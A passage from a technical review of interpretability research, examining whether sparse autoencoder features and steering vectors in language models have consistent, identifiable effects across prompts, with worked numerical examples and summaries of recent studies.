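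Hoang and colleagues require a ray to score at least 0.80. Two effects with a cosine of 0.80 are about 37 degrees apart. If a feature were tested on 64 prompts and its effects were otherwise identical, it would pass with at most 7 effects at right angles to the rest, or at most 3 pointing the opposite way.

A low score can have several causes, so FEGA runs further tests on features that are not rays. It checks whether the effects lie on one axis but reverse sign, cluster around a few separate directions, or fit into a space of only a few dimensions. If none of these fits well enough, FEGA may classify the effects as diffuse, meaning they spread over many dimensions. If the evidence doesn't support that either, it records the geometry as undefined. FEGA does not classify features with fewer than eight usable prompts.

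### Value-like and pointer-like features

Some variation is expected because of what a feature does. Hoang and colleagues borrow two terms from programming, where a value is stored data and a pointer holds the data's location. A value-like feature, such as one for Paris, carries the same information across prompts. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed a phrase the last time the phrase appeared.

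They looked for both kinds in Gemma-2-2B, using five tasks:

- Literal Sequence Copying shows the model a string of random words, repeats part of it later, and asks for the word that came next the first time.
- Word Content gives each set of trigger words its own answer. If "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", the model must answer "find" when both appear in a new jumble of words.
- PrOntoQA uses invented categories. After reading that every storpist is a stopin, the model has to apply the rule to a new name.
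- Token Translation gives a few example translations and asks for another. This is a mixed case, because the prompt sets the format but the model knows the translation from training.
- RAVEL asks which country a city is in. The answer comes from training, so the researchers treat its features as value-like.

For the first four tasks, they used 50,000 examples per task, all of which the model answered correctly. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all of the prompt templates. This left 4 to 78 features per task in each of three SAEs. For RAVEL, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of features that could make the model assign one city the country of another, and it selected thousands in each SAE.

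Removal tests support the claim that the pointer-like features, as a group, help the model look up answers in the prompt. When the researchers removed all nine Word Content features of one SAE, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. Across tasks and SAEs, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by between 4 and 82 percentage points, always by more than the average control did. These tests don't show that each feature is necessary.

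### How few features have a consistent effect

Very few features of either kind turned out to be rays:

| Features | Tested | Undefined | Diffuse | Few dimensions | Axis or clusters | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like and mixed, all three SAEs | 239 | 159 | 74 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 4,760 | 1,860 | 1,078 | 12 | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 441 | 277 | 424 | 11 | 14 |
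| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 759 | 452 | 530 | 3 | 6 |

The first row counts a feature once for every task that selected it. Its result fits the idea that a feature can act as a pointer. A feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so it can't have one fixed effect on the logits.

The value-like features are more surprising, because we might expect a feature that always carries the same fact to have the same effect everywhere. Only 25 of 10,632 (about 0.2%) were rays, compared with 1.3% of pointer-like features, though only three pointer-like features were rays, which is too few for a serious comparison. Value-like features did differ from pointer-like ones in that the effects of 14–36% of them, depending on the SAE, fitted into a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might raise "Japan" on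 one prompt and words related to Spanish on another, depending on how the sentence is phrased.

Rays were about 18 times as common among the TopK SAE's value-like features as among the ReLU SAE's. How consistently a model's features seem to act therefore also depends on the type of SAE that produced them.

### What the counts leave open

These results come from one layer of one model with about 2 billion parameters. The 0.80 threshold is a choice, and the table doesn't show how many features narrowly missed it. The undefined features failed the ray test, so they belong in the total when calculating how rare rays are. But FEGA didn't find them to be diffuse, and they make up two-thirds of the pointer-like group. Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse, which is true of 74 of the 80 classified features but only 31% of all 239 pointer-like features.

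FEGA may also exaggerate the inconsistency of features with weak effects. It drops effects that are numerically zero, but C_ray gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. The researchers checked their calculations by running the model in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If they also used bfloat16 in the main experiments, rounding could have made the weakest effects point in unrelated directions.

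A more basic problem is that a feature can affect different logits on different prompts while serving the same function. In the copying task, the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt by design, so a feature that reliably supported copying would have to promote different tokens. "Helps copy the word that came next" could be a robust explanation of such a feature, but "promotes fruit words" would not be. To test the first explanation, a researcher would have to measure how steering affects the correct answer on each prompt.

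A steady effect on the logits can count against an explanation of a steering vector in terms of its function. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a model perform a task. When the prompt kept the task but reassigned the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. The vectors seem to have pushed the models towards particular outputs more than towards doing the task.

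FEGA also measures the effect of removing a feature at its natural value, whereas steering often amplifies features far beyond that value. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis of steering vectors implies that very strong steering produces nearly the same output on every prompt. If SAE features behave similarly, strong steering could produce a consistent effect even for a feature whose ordinary contribution varies a lot.

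### A second measurement

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* supports the main finding with a different method. It adds each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of passages from Wikipedia, then compares the change in logits on each passage with the feature's average change. Its main score is the average cosine between the two, ignoring the sign:

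| Model | Average cosine with the feature's average effect |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.54–0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17–0.21 |

The ranges cover groups of features that the study expected to have more or less consistent effects.

These scores help judge whether the 0.80 threshold is too strict. If a feature's effects are similar in size and don't reverse, its C_ray is roughly the square of its average cosine, so it needs an average cosine of about 0.89 to count as a ray. That is demanding, since even the more consistent Pythia features would narrowly miss the threshold with a C_ray of about 0.77. But Hoang and colleagues studied features at the same layer as the Gemma features, whose average cosine of 0.2 gives a C_ray of only about 0.04. A somewhat lower threshold would probably not have classified many more of their features as rays.

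The Gemma effects also often reversed direction. When reversals count as negative cosines, the group averages fall to between 0.07 and 0.10. Even 256 equally large effects in unrelated directions would average about 0.06, because each effect is included in the average it is compared with. Counting reversals made no difference in the GPT-2 and Pythia groups.

The push in this study changed Gemma's predictions by a KL divergence of only about 0.001, compared with the 0.25 or more that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to test descriptions. But the small size of the push alone can't explain the low scores, since it changed GPT-2's predictions even less and had much more consistent effects there. The study also included passages where the feature was inactive, which FEGA leaves out. The two larger models use different types of SAE from the two smaller ones, so it is unclear whether the model's size,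 the SAE or something else makes the effects less consistent.

The study used properties such as how crowded a feature's decoder direction is to predict which features would act consistently. The predictions worked in the small models. In GPT-2, features predicted to be consistent scored 0.61 on new passages, against 0.54 for those predicted to be inconsistent. In Gemma and Llama, the two groups did not clearly differ. Crowded features in Pythia tended to have less consistent effects, whereas Khan and colleagues mostly found that crowded refusal features needed less strength to steer. A feature that is easy to steer may therefore be a poor choice for a stable explanation.

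### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Research on steering vectors offers more evidence about steering's effects on individual prompts. These vectors are not SAE features, and the findings may not apply to SAE features. However, researchers choose the target behaviour in advance, so they can check on each prompt whether steering moved the model towards or away from it.

In an early large test, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors by contrastive activation addition for 40 datasets of two-choice questions. They used two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured

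m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(answer that does not)

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means that it works backwards. On every dataset, the slopes ranged from positive to negative. On several, the vector worked backwards on almost half of the questions.

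The answer format was part of the cause. Steering worked better in some datasets when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled B, and in others when it was labelled A. The choice between "Yes" and "No" had a similar influence. These effects appeared even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data used to build the vectors. In some datasets, the format explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

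This can reverse a vector's effect on some questions. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 because of the behaviour and also promotes the letter B by 2. Then m rises by 3 when B is the target answer and falls by 1 when A is. If A and B are the target equally often, the vector raises m by 1 on average but lowers it on half of the questions.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work well on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They transferred somewhat better when the instructions had little effect on the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

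More recently, *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that steering vectors still had no meaningful effect on about a quarter of the prompts at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed the logits, but many completions became incoherent or drifted off topic. A researcher who raises the strength until the vector affects every prompt may therefore be testing it mostly on damaged text.

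### Seven ways to build a vector for the same behaviour

Reversed effects might come from poor training prompts, in which case better prompts would fix them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 of these datasets. They varied whether the training prompts included a filled-in answer, an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, and five example answers. The two contrasting prompts would be identical without at least one of these, so there were seven possible combinations. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, which always used the same plain format.

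In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering vectors built with each of seven prompt types worked on average, and no type was clearly best. But steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets and from 29% to 43% across prompt types. Even on the six datasets that were easiest to steer, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%. Pairs of vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types also differed considerably, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

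The choice of behaviour therefore mattered more than the choice of training prompt. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too. But both studies used multiple-choice questions, so we can infer little from them about how often steering would backfire in ordinary conversation.

### What predicts a reliable steering vector

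Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activation differences that are averaged to make each steering vector. The vector represents these differences well if they point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel out, and the vector may resemble none of them.

The thesis shows this cancellation in the lengths of the vectors. An individual difference was typically about twice as long as the average vector on the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long on the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with that vector would be about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second. So even the vectors that worked best were fairly rough summaries of their examples.

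The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of answer. The researchers placed all the activations on a line along the steering vector and calculated

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

where the plus and minus signs stand for answers that do and do not show the behaviour. Suppose the two means are at 1 and −1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and they hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so a position on the line says little about which answer the model has just read.

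Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement between the differences and better separation were both associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. However, another result in the thesis suggests that higher agreement alone doesn't make steering reliable. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more, but the resulting vectors worked no better. One possible reason is that the repeated instruction adds the same difference to every pair. The thesis acknowledges that its evidence is correlational, and suggests that agreement and reliable steering may both arise when a model represents a behaviour along a single direction.

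SAE features have no paired training examples, so researchers can't apply the first predictor to them directly. FEGA and the Wikipedia test instead compare a feature's effects across prompts, which requires running the model many times.

### Adapting the push to the prompt

Some steering methods adapt to the input, since a single direction and strength may not suit every prompt. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the direction fixed but learns to calculate a separate strength for each token from the current activation. *IDEEA* (2026) varies the direction. It groups activations into clusters, derives several directions for the same concept, and chooses between them based on the activation at the last token. One version uses the direction of the nearest cluster.

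Methods that use a learned rule to pick the steering strength or direction for each prompt may give better control, but they make the result harder to explain. If steering works only with such a rule, its success doesn't show that the direction has the same meaning on every prompt, because the result depends on both the direction and the rule.

### What an average effect hides

Most steering studies report an average over prompts. Very different patterns can produce the same one. Suppose that steering changes m, the gap between the logits of two answers, on ten questions:

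| Change in m | Average | Questions moved the wrong way | A fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on all ten | +1 | 0 | The direction promotes the behaviour |
| +3 on five, −1 on five | +1 | 5 | It promotes one answer label, and the behaviour a little |
| +10 on one, 0 on nine | +1 | 0 | It promotes the behaviour only in a rare context |

The second pattern resembles real data. Tan and colleagues found that on datasets with weak typical effects, the slopes often formed two separate clusters, sometimes with one below zero. A dataset about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones showed this split. "Slightly increases a preference for immediate rewards" would accurately summarize the average effect, but it would describe the effect on few of the individual questions.

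Averaging the logit changes themselves can be even more misleading. In the first of the two hand-worked FEGA examples, the average effect is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees away from the effect on each of the four prompts. A description based on this average would name both tokens, although the feature never promotes both on the same prompt. In the second example, the average is zero, so a researcher would conclude that the feature does nothing, even though it has a full-sized effect on every prompt.

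Averages can also make two directions look interchangeable when they are not. In Braun's thesis, vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Agreement on individual questions was much more mixed. Vectors trained on prompts with five examples and no other ingredient correlated negatively with many of the others, meaning they tended to work better on questions where those vectors worked worse.

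## How different directions can produce the same behaviour

A steering effect doesn't show that the model itself uses the steered direction to produce the behaviour, even if the effect holds on every prompt, because other directions might have the same effect. A direction is identifiable if the available evidence can distinguish it from all others. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are not identifiable.

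Averaging activation differences over a fixed set of prompts gives exactly one steering vector, but it is still uncertain which part of that vector produces the behaviour, and therefore whether the vector represents a concept such as honesty.

### The null-space argument

The argument uses the same small-push approximation as before: steering with a vector v at strength α changes the logits by about αJv, where the sensitivity matrix J is known as the Jacobian. The null space of J contains every vector n for which Jn = 0, meaning that a small push along n leaves the logits unchanged. Adding such a vector to v therefore makes no difference:

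J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

The same holds for any multiple of n, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect as v.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model has a single logit. On one prompt J is (1, 0), and on another it is (1, 0.5):

| Steering vector | Change in logit, J = (1, 0) | Change in logit, J = (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

The first prompt can't distinguish the two vectors, but the second can.

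### Null directions that differ between prompts

Venkatesh and Kurapath count two vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same outputs on every prompt. A null vector must therefore be in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Adding a prompt can only shrink this shared null space or leave it unchanged, and in the example two prompts leave only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that varied prompts could have this effect, but they assume that in practice all prompts depend on the same few directions. They illustrate this assumption but do not measure whether it holds.

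Adding a direction can leave the logits exactly unchanged on one prompt but change them on another. In the earlier toy model, the logits were the activation divided by its length. If the activation is (3, 4), adding (3, 4) doubles its length and leaves the logits at (0.60, 0.80). If the activation is (3, −4), adding the same vector changes the logits from (0.60, −0.80) to (1, 0).

Averaging the Jacobians of many prompts doesn't solve the problem. The average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), so (0, 1) appears to have no effect even though it raises the logit on one prompt and lowers it on the other. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and illustrate this with four open models.

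A language model may not have an exact null space. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle layers, the direction a layer transmits most strongly is transmitted 100 to 1,000 times as strongly as the one it transmits least. In early and late layers the ratio reaches about a million, but no layer erases a direction completely.

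These differences compound across layers. Measured from the first layer to the last, the effective rank, which reflects how many directions carry most of the effect, was only about 7 out of 4,096. Training seems to produce this narrowing, since the effective rank in OLMo 3 7B fell from about 326 before training to 42 at the end of pretraining. Most directions therefore have a weak effect, but a larger push can compensate. The evidence better supports practical non-identifiability, meaning that different directions can't be distinguished by their effects within a range of strengths and up to some measurement error, than exact equivalence.

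### Pushes outside the linear range

The proof applies only where the linear approximation holds. Suppose the logit is x + y² and the activation starts at (0, 0), so that J = (1, 0). At strength 0.1, steering with (1, 0) raises the logit by 0.10 and steering with (1, 1) raises it by 0.11. At strength 3, the increases are 3 and 12. Strong steering can therefore distinguish vectors that have nearly the same effect at low strength, but it may do so by activating pathways that ordinary text does not activate.

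Venkatesh and Kurapath compared vectors at strengths up to 3 and found that the resulting trait scores stayed close. This suggests that nonlinearity did not make the vectors' effects on those traits diverge, but a classifier score can miss other differences in the text.

### Tests on two models and five traits

These experiments steered the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each vector was built from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, and classifiers scored the steered text from 0 to 1. Vectors were compared using Cohen's d, the difference between their average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. Two vectors counted as equivalent if d was between −0.2 and 0.2.

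| Comparison | Result (size of d, ignoring sign) |
|---|---|
| Original vector against the same vector plus a random one at right angles, 10 random vectors per trait | Averages of 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen |
| The same, with 50 random vectors per trait | Averages from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on trait and model |
| Original vector against the direction along which activations vary most (the first principal component) | Between 0.005 and 0.252 |
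| Original vector against the same vector plus a random one, on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres | Mostly small, but about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts |

In the third comparison, the cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. If vectors this different have the same effect, a successful steering test is weak evidence of which direction the model uses.

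However, the random vectors in the first test may have been too small to matter. They had length one, but the researchers did not rescale the steering vectors or report their lengths. If a steering vector had length 10, adding a unit vector at right angles would give a new vector with a cosine of 0.995 to the original, so the test would compare two nearly identical vectors.

In a separate test that matched the vectors' lengths, adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering did, so these random vectors were clearly not in the null space. Replacing the steering vector with such a vector moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the random vector to it. Adding would therefore change the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing, even if the logits were equally sensitive to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress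 that adding changed the logits less than replacing did, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. Qwen's ratios, however, were all between 0.67 and 0.73, close to what equal sensitivity would produce.

Their estimate of the null space's size is also weak evidence. They count 57 to 63 active directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations and 116 to 139 in Qwen's 2,048-dimensional ones. These counts measure how activations vary across 200 prompts, not how changing the activations affects the logits. With one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 199. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the estimated null space matches the Jacobian's.

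### Whether no difference means equivalence

Two vectors will also get similar trait scores if neither affects the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores at different strengths, but their tables don't give an effect size for steering compared with no steering. Steering did change the logits, but that doesn't necessarily change the trait.

This matters most for the paper's most striking case, two sentiment vectors for Llama with a cosine of −0.54 and a d of 0.19. The paper describes them as pointing in nearly opposite directions. But one is a principal component, which has no natural sign, so reversing it would give an equally valid vector with a cosine of +0.54. In the linear range, reversing a vector also reverses its effect, so steering with the reversed component would have been a useful check. If both versions had matched the other vector's effect, none of the three could have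 had much effect on sentiment.

A small d also does not establish equivalence. An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fall within the 0.2 threshold, but for two independent sets of 100 outputs, the 95% interval extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate. However, chance alone would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11 between two sets with the same true average, so the averages of 0.119 and 0.131 are close to what we would expect if the added vectors had no effect on the trait.

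The larger values of d are harder to dismiss. In the test with 50 random vectors, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values near 0.7 to noisy classifier scores for truthfulness and agreeableness, but noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which makes d smaller for a given difference in mean scores.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the part of a steering vector at right angles to the ideal steering direction for a prompt can help the concept appear or suppress it, and that this effect differs from prompt to prompt. They tested this theory on 100 concepts.

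### Different vectors that do the same job

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies steering vectors that make a model treat a codename as the thing it stands for, such as "City 12345" for London. One can train such a vector or compute it by subtracting the codename's activation from the real name's. In early layers, the subtraction vector also worked on test questions. But in a version of the task that used functions instead of cities, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the subtraction vector, and those trained from different random seeds had low similarity with each other.

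Sampling noise is unlikely to explain all such differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from subsets of a set of 500 activation pairs with the vector built from all 500. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.95 on most of the 36 datasets. The overlap between the subsets and the full set raises this figure somewhat, but the thesis's vectors for different prompt types often differed far more.

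*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) provides a third, weaker example. A Gemma-3 12B vector built from one benchmark pointed in a different direction from vectors built from two others, but still worked on one of those two benchmarks. The example is weaker because the first vector came from layer 3, and directions in different layers aren't directly comparable.

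Steering vectors with low cosine similarity may still share the component that produces the behaviour. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both raise the logit by 1 when J = (1, 0). In 100 dimensions, 100 mutually orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with the same direction, though each would need to be ten times as long as a vector pointing straight along that direction to move the activation equally far along it. If several vectors that produce the behaviour share such a component, it is a better candidate for an explanation than any one of them.

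### SAE dictionaries have no fixed set of features

An SAE offers a finite list of directions, but the list depends on how researchers train the SAE. Identification seems easier with such a list because a steering test then has to distinguish a feature only from the others on it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Adding features that had no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Even in the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768.

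Larger dictionaries add some missing features, but they also contain features that can be partly broken down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features, to express each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. A judge model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes the features.

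Sparsity encourages an SAE to combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can instead learn nine features, one for each coloured shape, and activate only one at a time. If a researcher amplifies the SAE's "blue square" feature and the model writes about blue squares, the result is equally consistent with the model using a single "blue square" feature and with it using separate "blue" and "square" features that were amplified together.

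Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Their study covered only two small models and no very large SAEs, so it doesn't rule out that another method could find a canonical set.

### Features that change with the training seed

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, the figure was 42%.

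Some unshared features had accurate labels. One tracked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it was active. Its average cosine with its closest counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. An accurate label therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature would appear in another training run. Even features matched at the 0.7 threshold could have different steering effects, because their directions are about 46 degrees apart.

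Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often.

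Together, the unstable features still occupied similar regions of activation space in every run, although each run divided those regions differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features within it, which reappeared only about 25% of the time. For such features, an explanation of the whole region may be robust even if explanations of single directions are not.

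### SAEs with partly random directions

Successfully editing a model's answers doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested edits such as making Gemma-2-2B place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Each edit used a trained mask to select which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

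| SAE version | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of random starting directions | About 0.73 |
| Random encoder directions, never updated | 0.63 |
| Random decoder directions, never updated | 0.57–0.62 |

Only the second version matches the fully trained SAE, and that version's directions are not purely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point. The versions with fully fixed directions did much worse, though better than an edit with no effect.

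The mask can also select many features at once, so the score measures whether the dictionary contains a useful combination of them. It doesn't show that any single feature has the meaning in its label. The fully trained SAE's score is therefore weak evidence for individual explanations, even if its dictionary is better than a random one.

### Whether sparsity can narrow the choice

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that extra structural constraints could make directions identifiable, but did not test any. A simple constraint would be to choose the shortest vector that has the same effect. In the two-dimensional example with J = (1, 0), that would be (1, 0). But which vector is shortest depends on how the activation's coordinates are scaled, and the model may not use that vector.

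Sparsity constrains an SAE's directions more than reconstruction does. If activations are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), an SAE with those two directions needs only one active feature at a time. An SAE with directions halfway between the axes could also reconstruct the activations perfectly, but it would need two active features, so sparsity favours the first SAE.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether sparsity identifies the right directions, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all the directions appeared equally often, a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest feature values, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%.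 So sparsity can identify the right directions under favourable conditions, but it didn't do so reliably even in this simplified setting.

On real GPT-2 activations, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the type and degree of sparsity affect how many features recur across seeds:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
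| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Allowing fewer active features made TopK SAEs more stable but less accurate. The ReLU SAE was the most stable and the least accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling the features that recurred most often across runs, initialising an SAE with them and briefly retraining it. The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

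Finding the same feature across training seeds is useful evidence that its direction isn't arbitrary. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, although many labels still predicted activations well. But a stable feature can still combine concepts, since every run might learn "blue square" for the same reason.

Data about how concepts change could help separate such combinations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that each concept has its own steering vector if a method identifies the concepts' directions apart from their order and scale. If the method identifies them only up to an arbitrary linear mixture, each vector may change every concept. Undoing the mixture requires pairs of examples that differ in just one concept, such as a blue square and a red square.

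## When steering creates internal states the model would not reach by itself

Steering can mislead even along a direction the model uses. Strong steering can produce off-distribution activations, meaning ones that ordinary text never produces, and later layers may respond to them in ways that play no part in the model's usual processing.

Suppose a feed-forward unit computes ReLU(x − 3), where x is the activation's coordinate along some direction. On ordinary text, x stays between 0 and 1, so the unit always outputs 0. Steering that adds 5 raises x to between 5 and 6, and the unit outputs between 2 and 3. If this output promotes words about bridges, the steered model writes about bridges on every prompt, and a researcher may label the direction "bridges" even though the unit has never influenced an unsteered answer. Adding 2 or less to x has no effect, so the researcher could easily conclude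 that the direction just needs strong steering.

If steering puts a model into an internal state it would not reach by itself, the claim "Adding 5 along this direction makes the model write about bridges" would still be true, but it would not show that the model uses the direction to represent bridges.

### How common off-distribution activations are

An activation can be off-distribution even if each of its coordinates has a normal value. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. If an experimenter combines the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another, the result can be r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc.

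They then measured how far three common interventions move activations. The first adds the average difference in activations between two conditions. The second replaces activations with an SAE's approximation. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that copying a value along it changes the model's answer as intended. They tested the first two on Llama 3 8B and the third on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. In all three tests, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

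The SAE result did not involve steering, so methods that continue from the decoded vector start with an off-distribution activation even before they steer. Steering can then move that activation much further off-distribution. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An intervention can move a model far from the states it reaches by itself without being misleading. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, for example because it lies in the null space of the next layer's weights. Moving a coordinate from 2 to 40 can also be harmless if later layers depend only on its sign. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since one that doesn't change the output can still invalidate a claim about the steps in between.

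A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output under intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four input coordinates and three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. The steering vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), is the average A activation minus the average B activation.

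| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first example | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second example | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

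Steering changes the output for both B examples to A. For the first example, it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while for the second it works through unit 1, which natural A inputs also use. Someone who looked only at the outputs would judge both equally successful.

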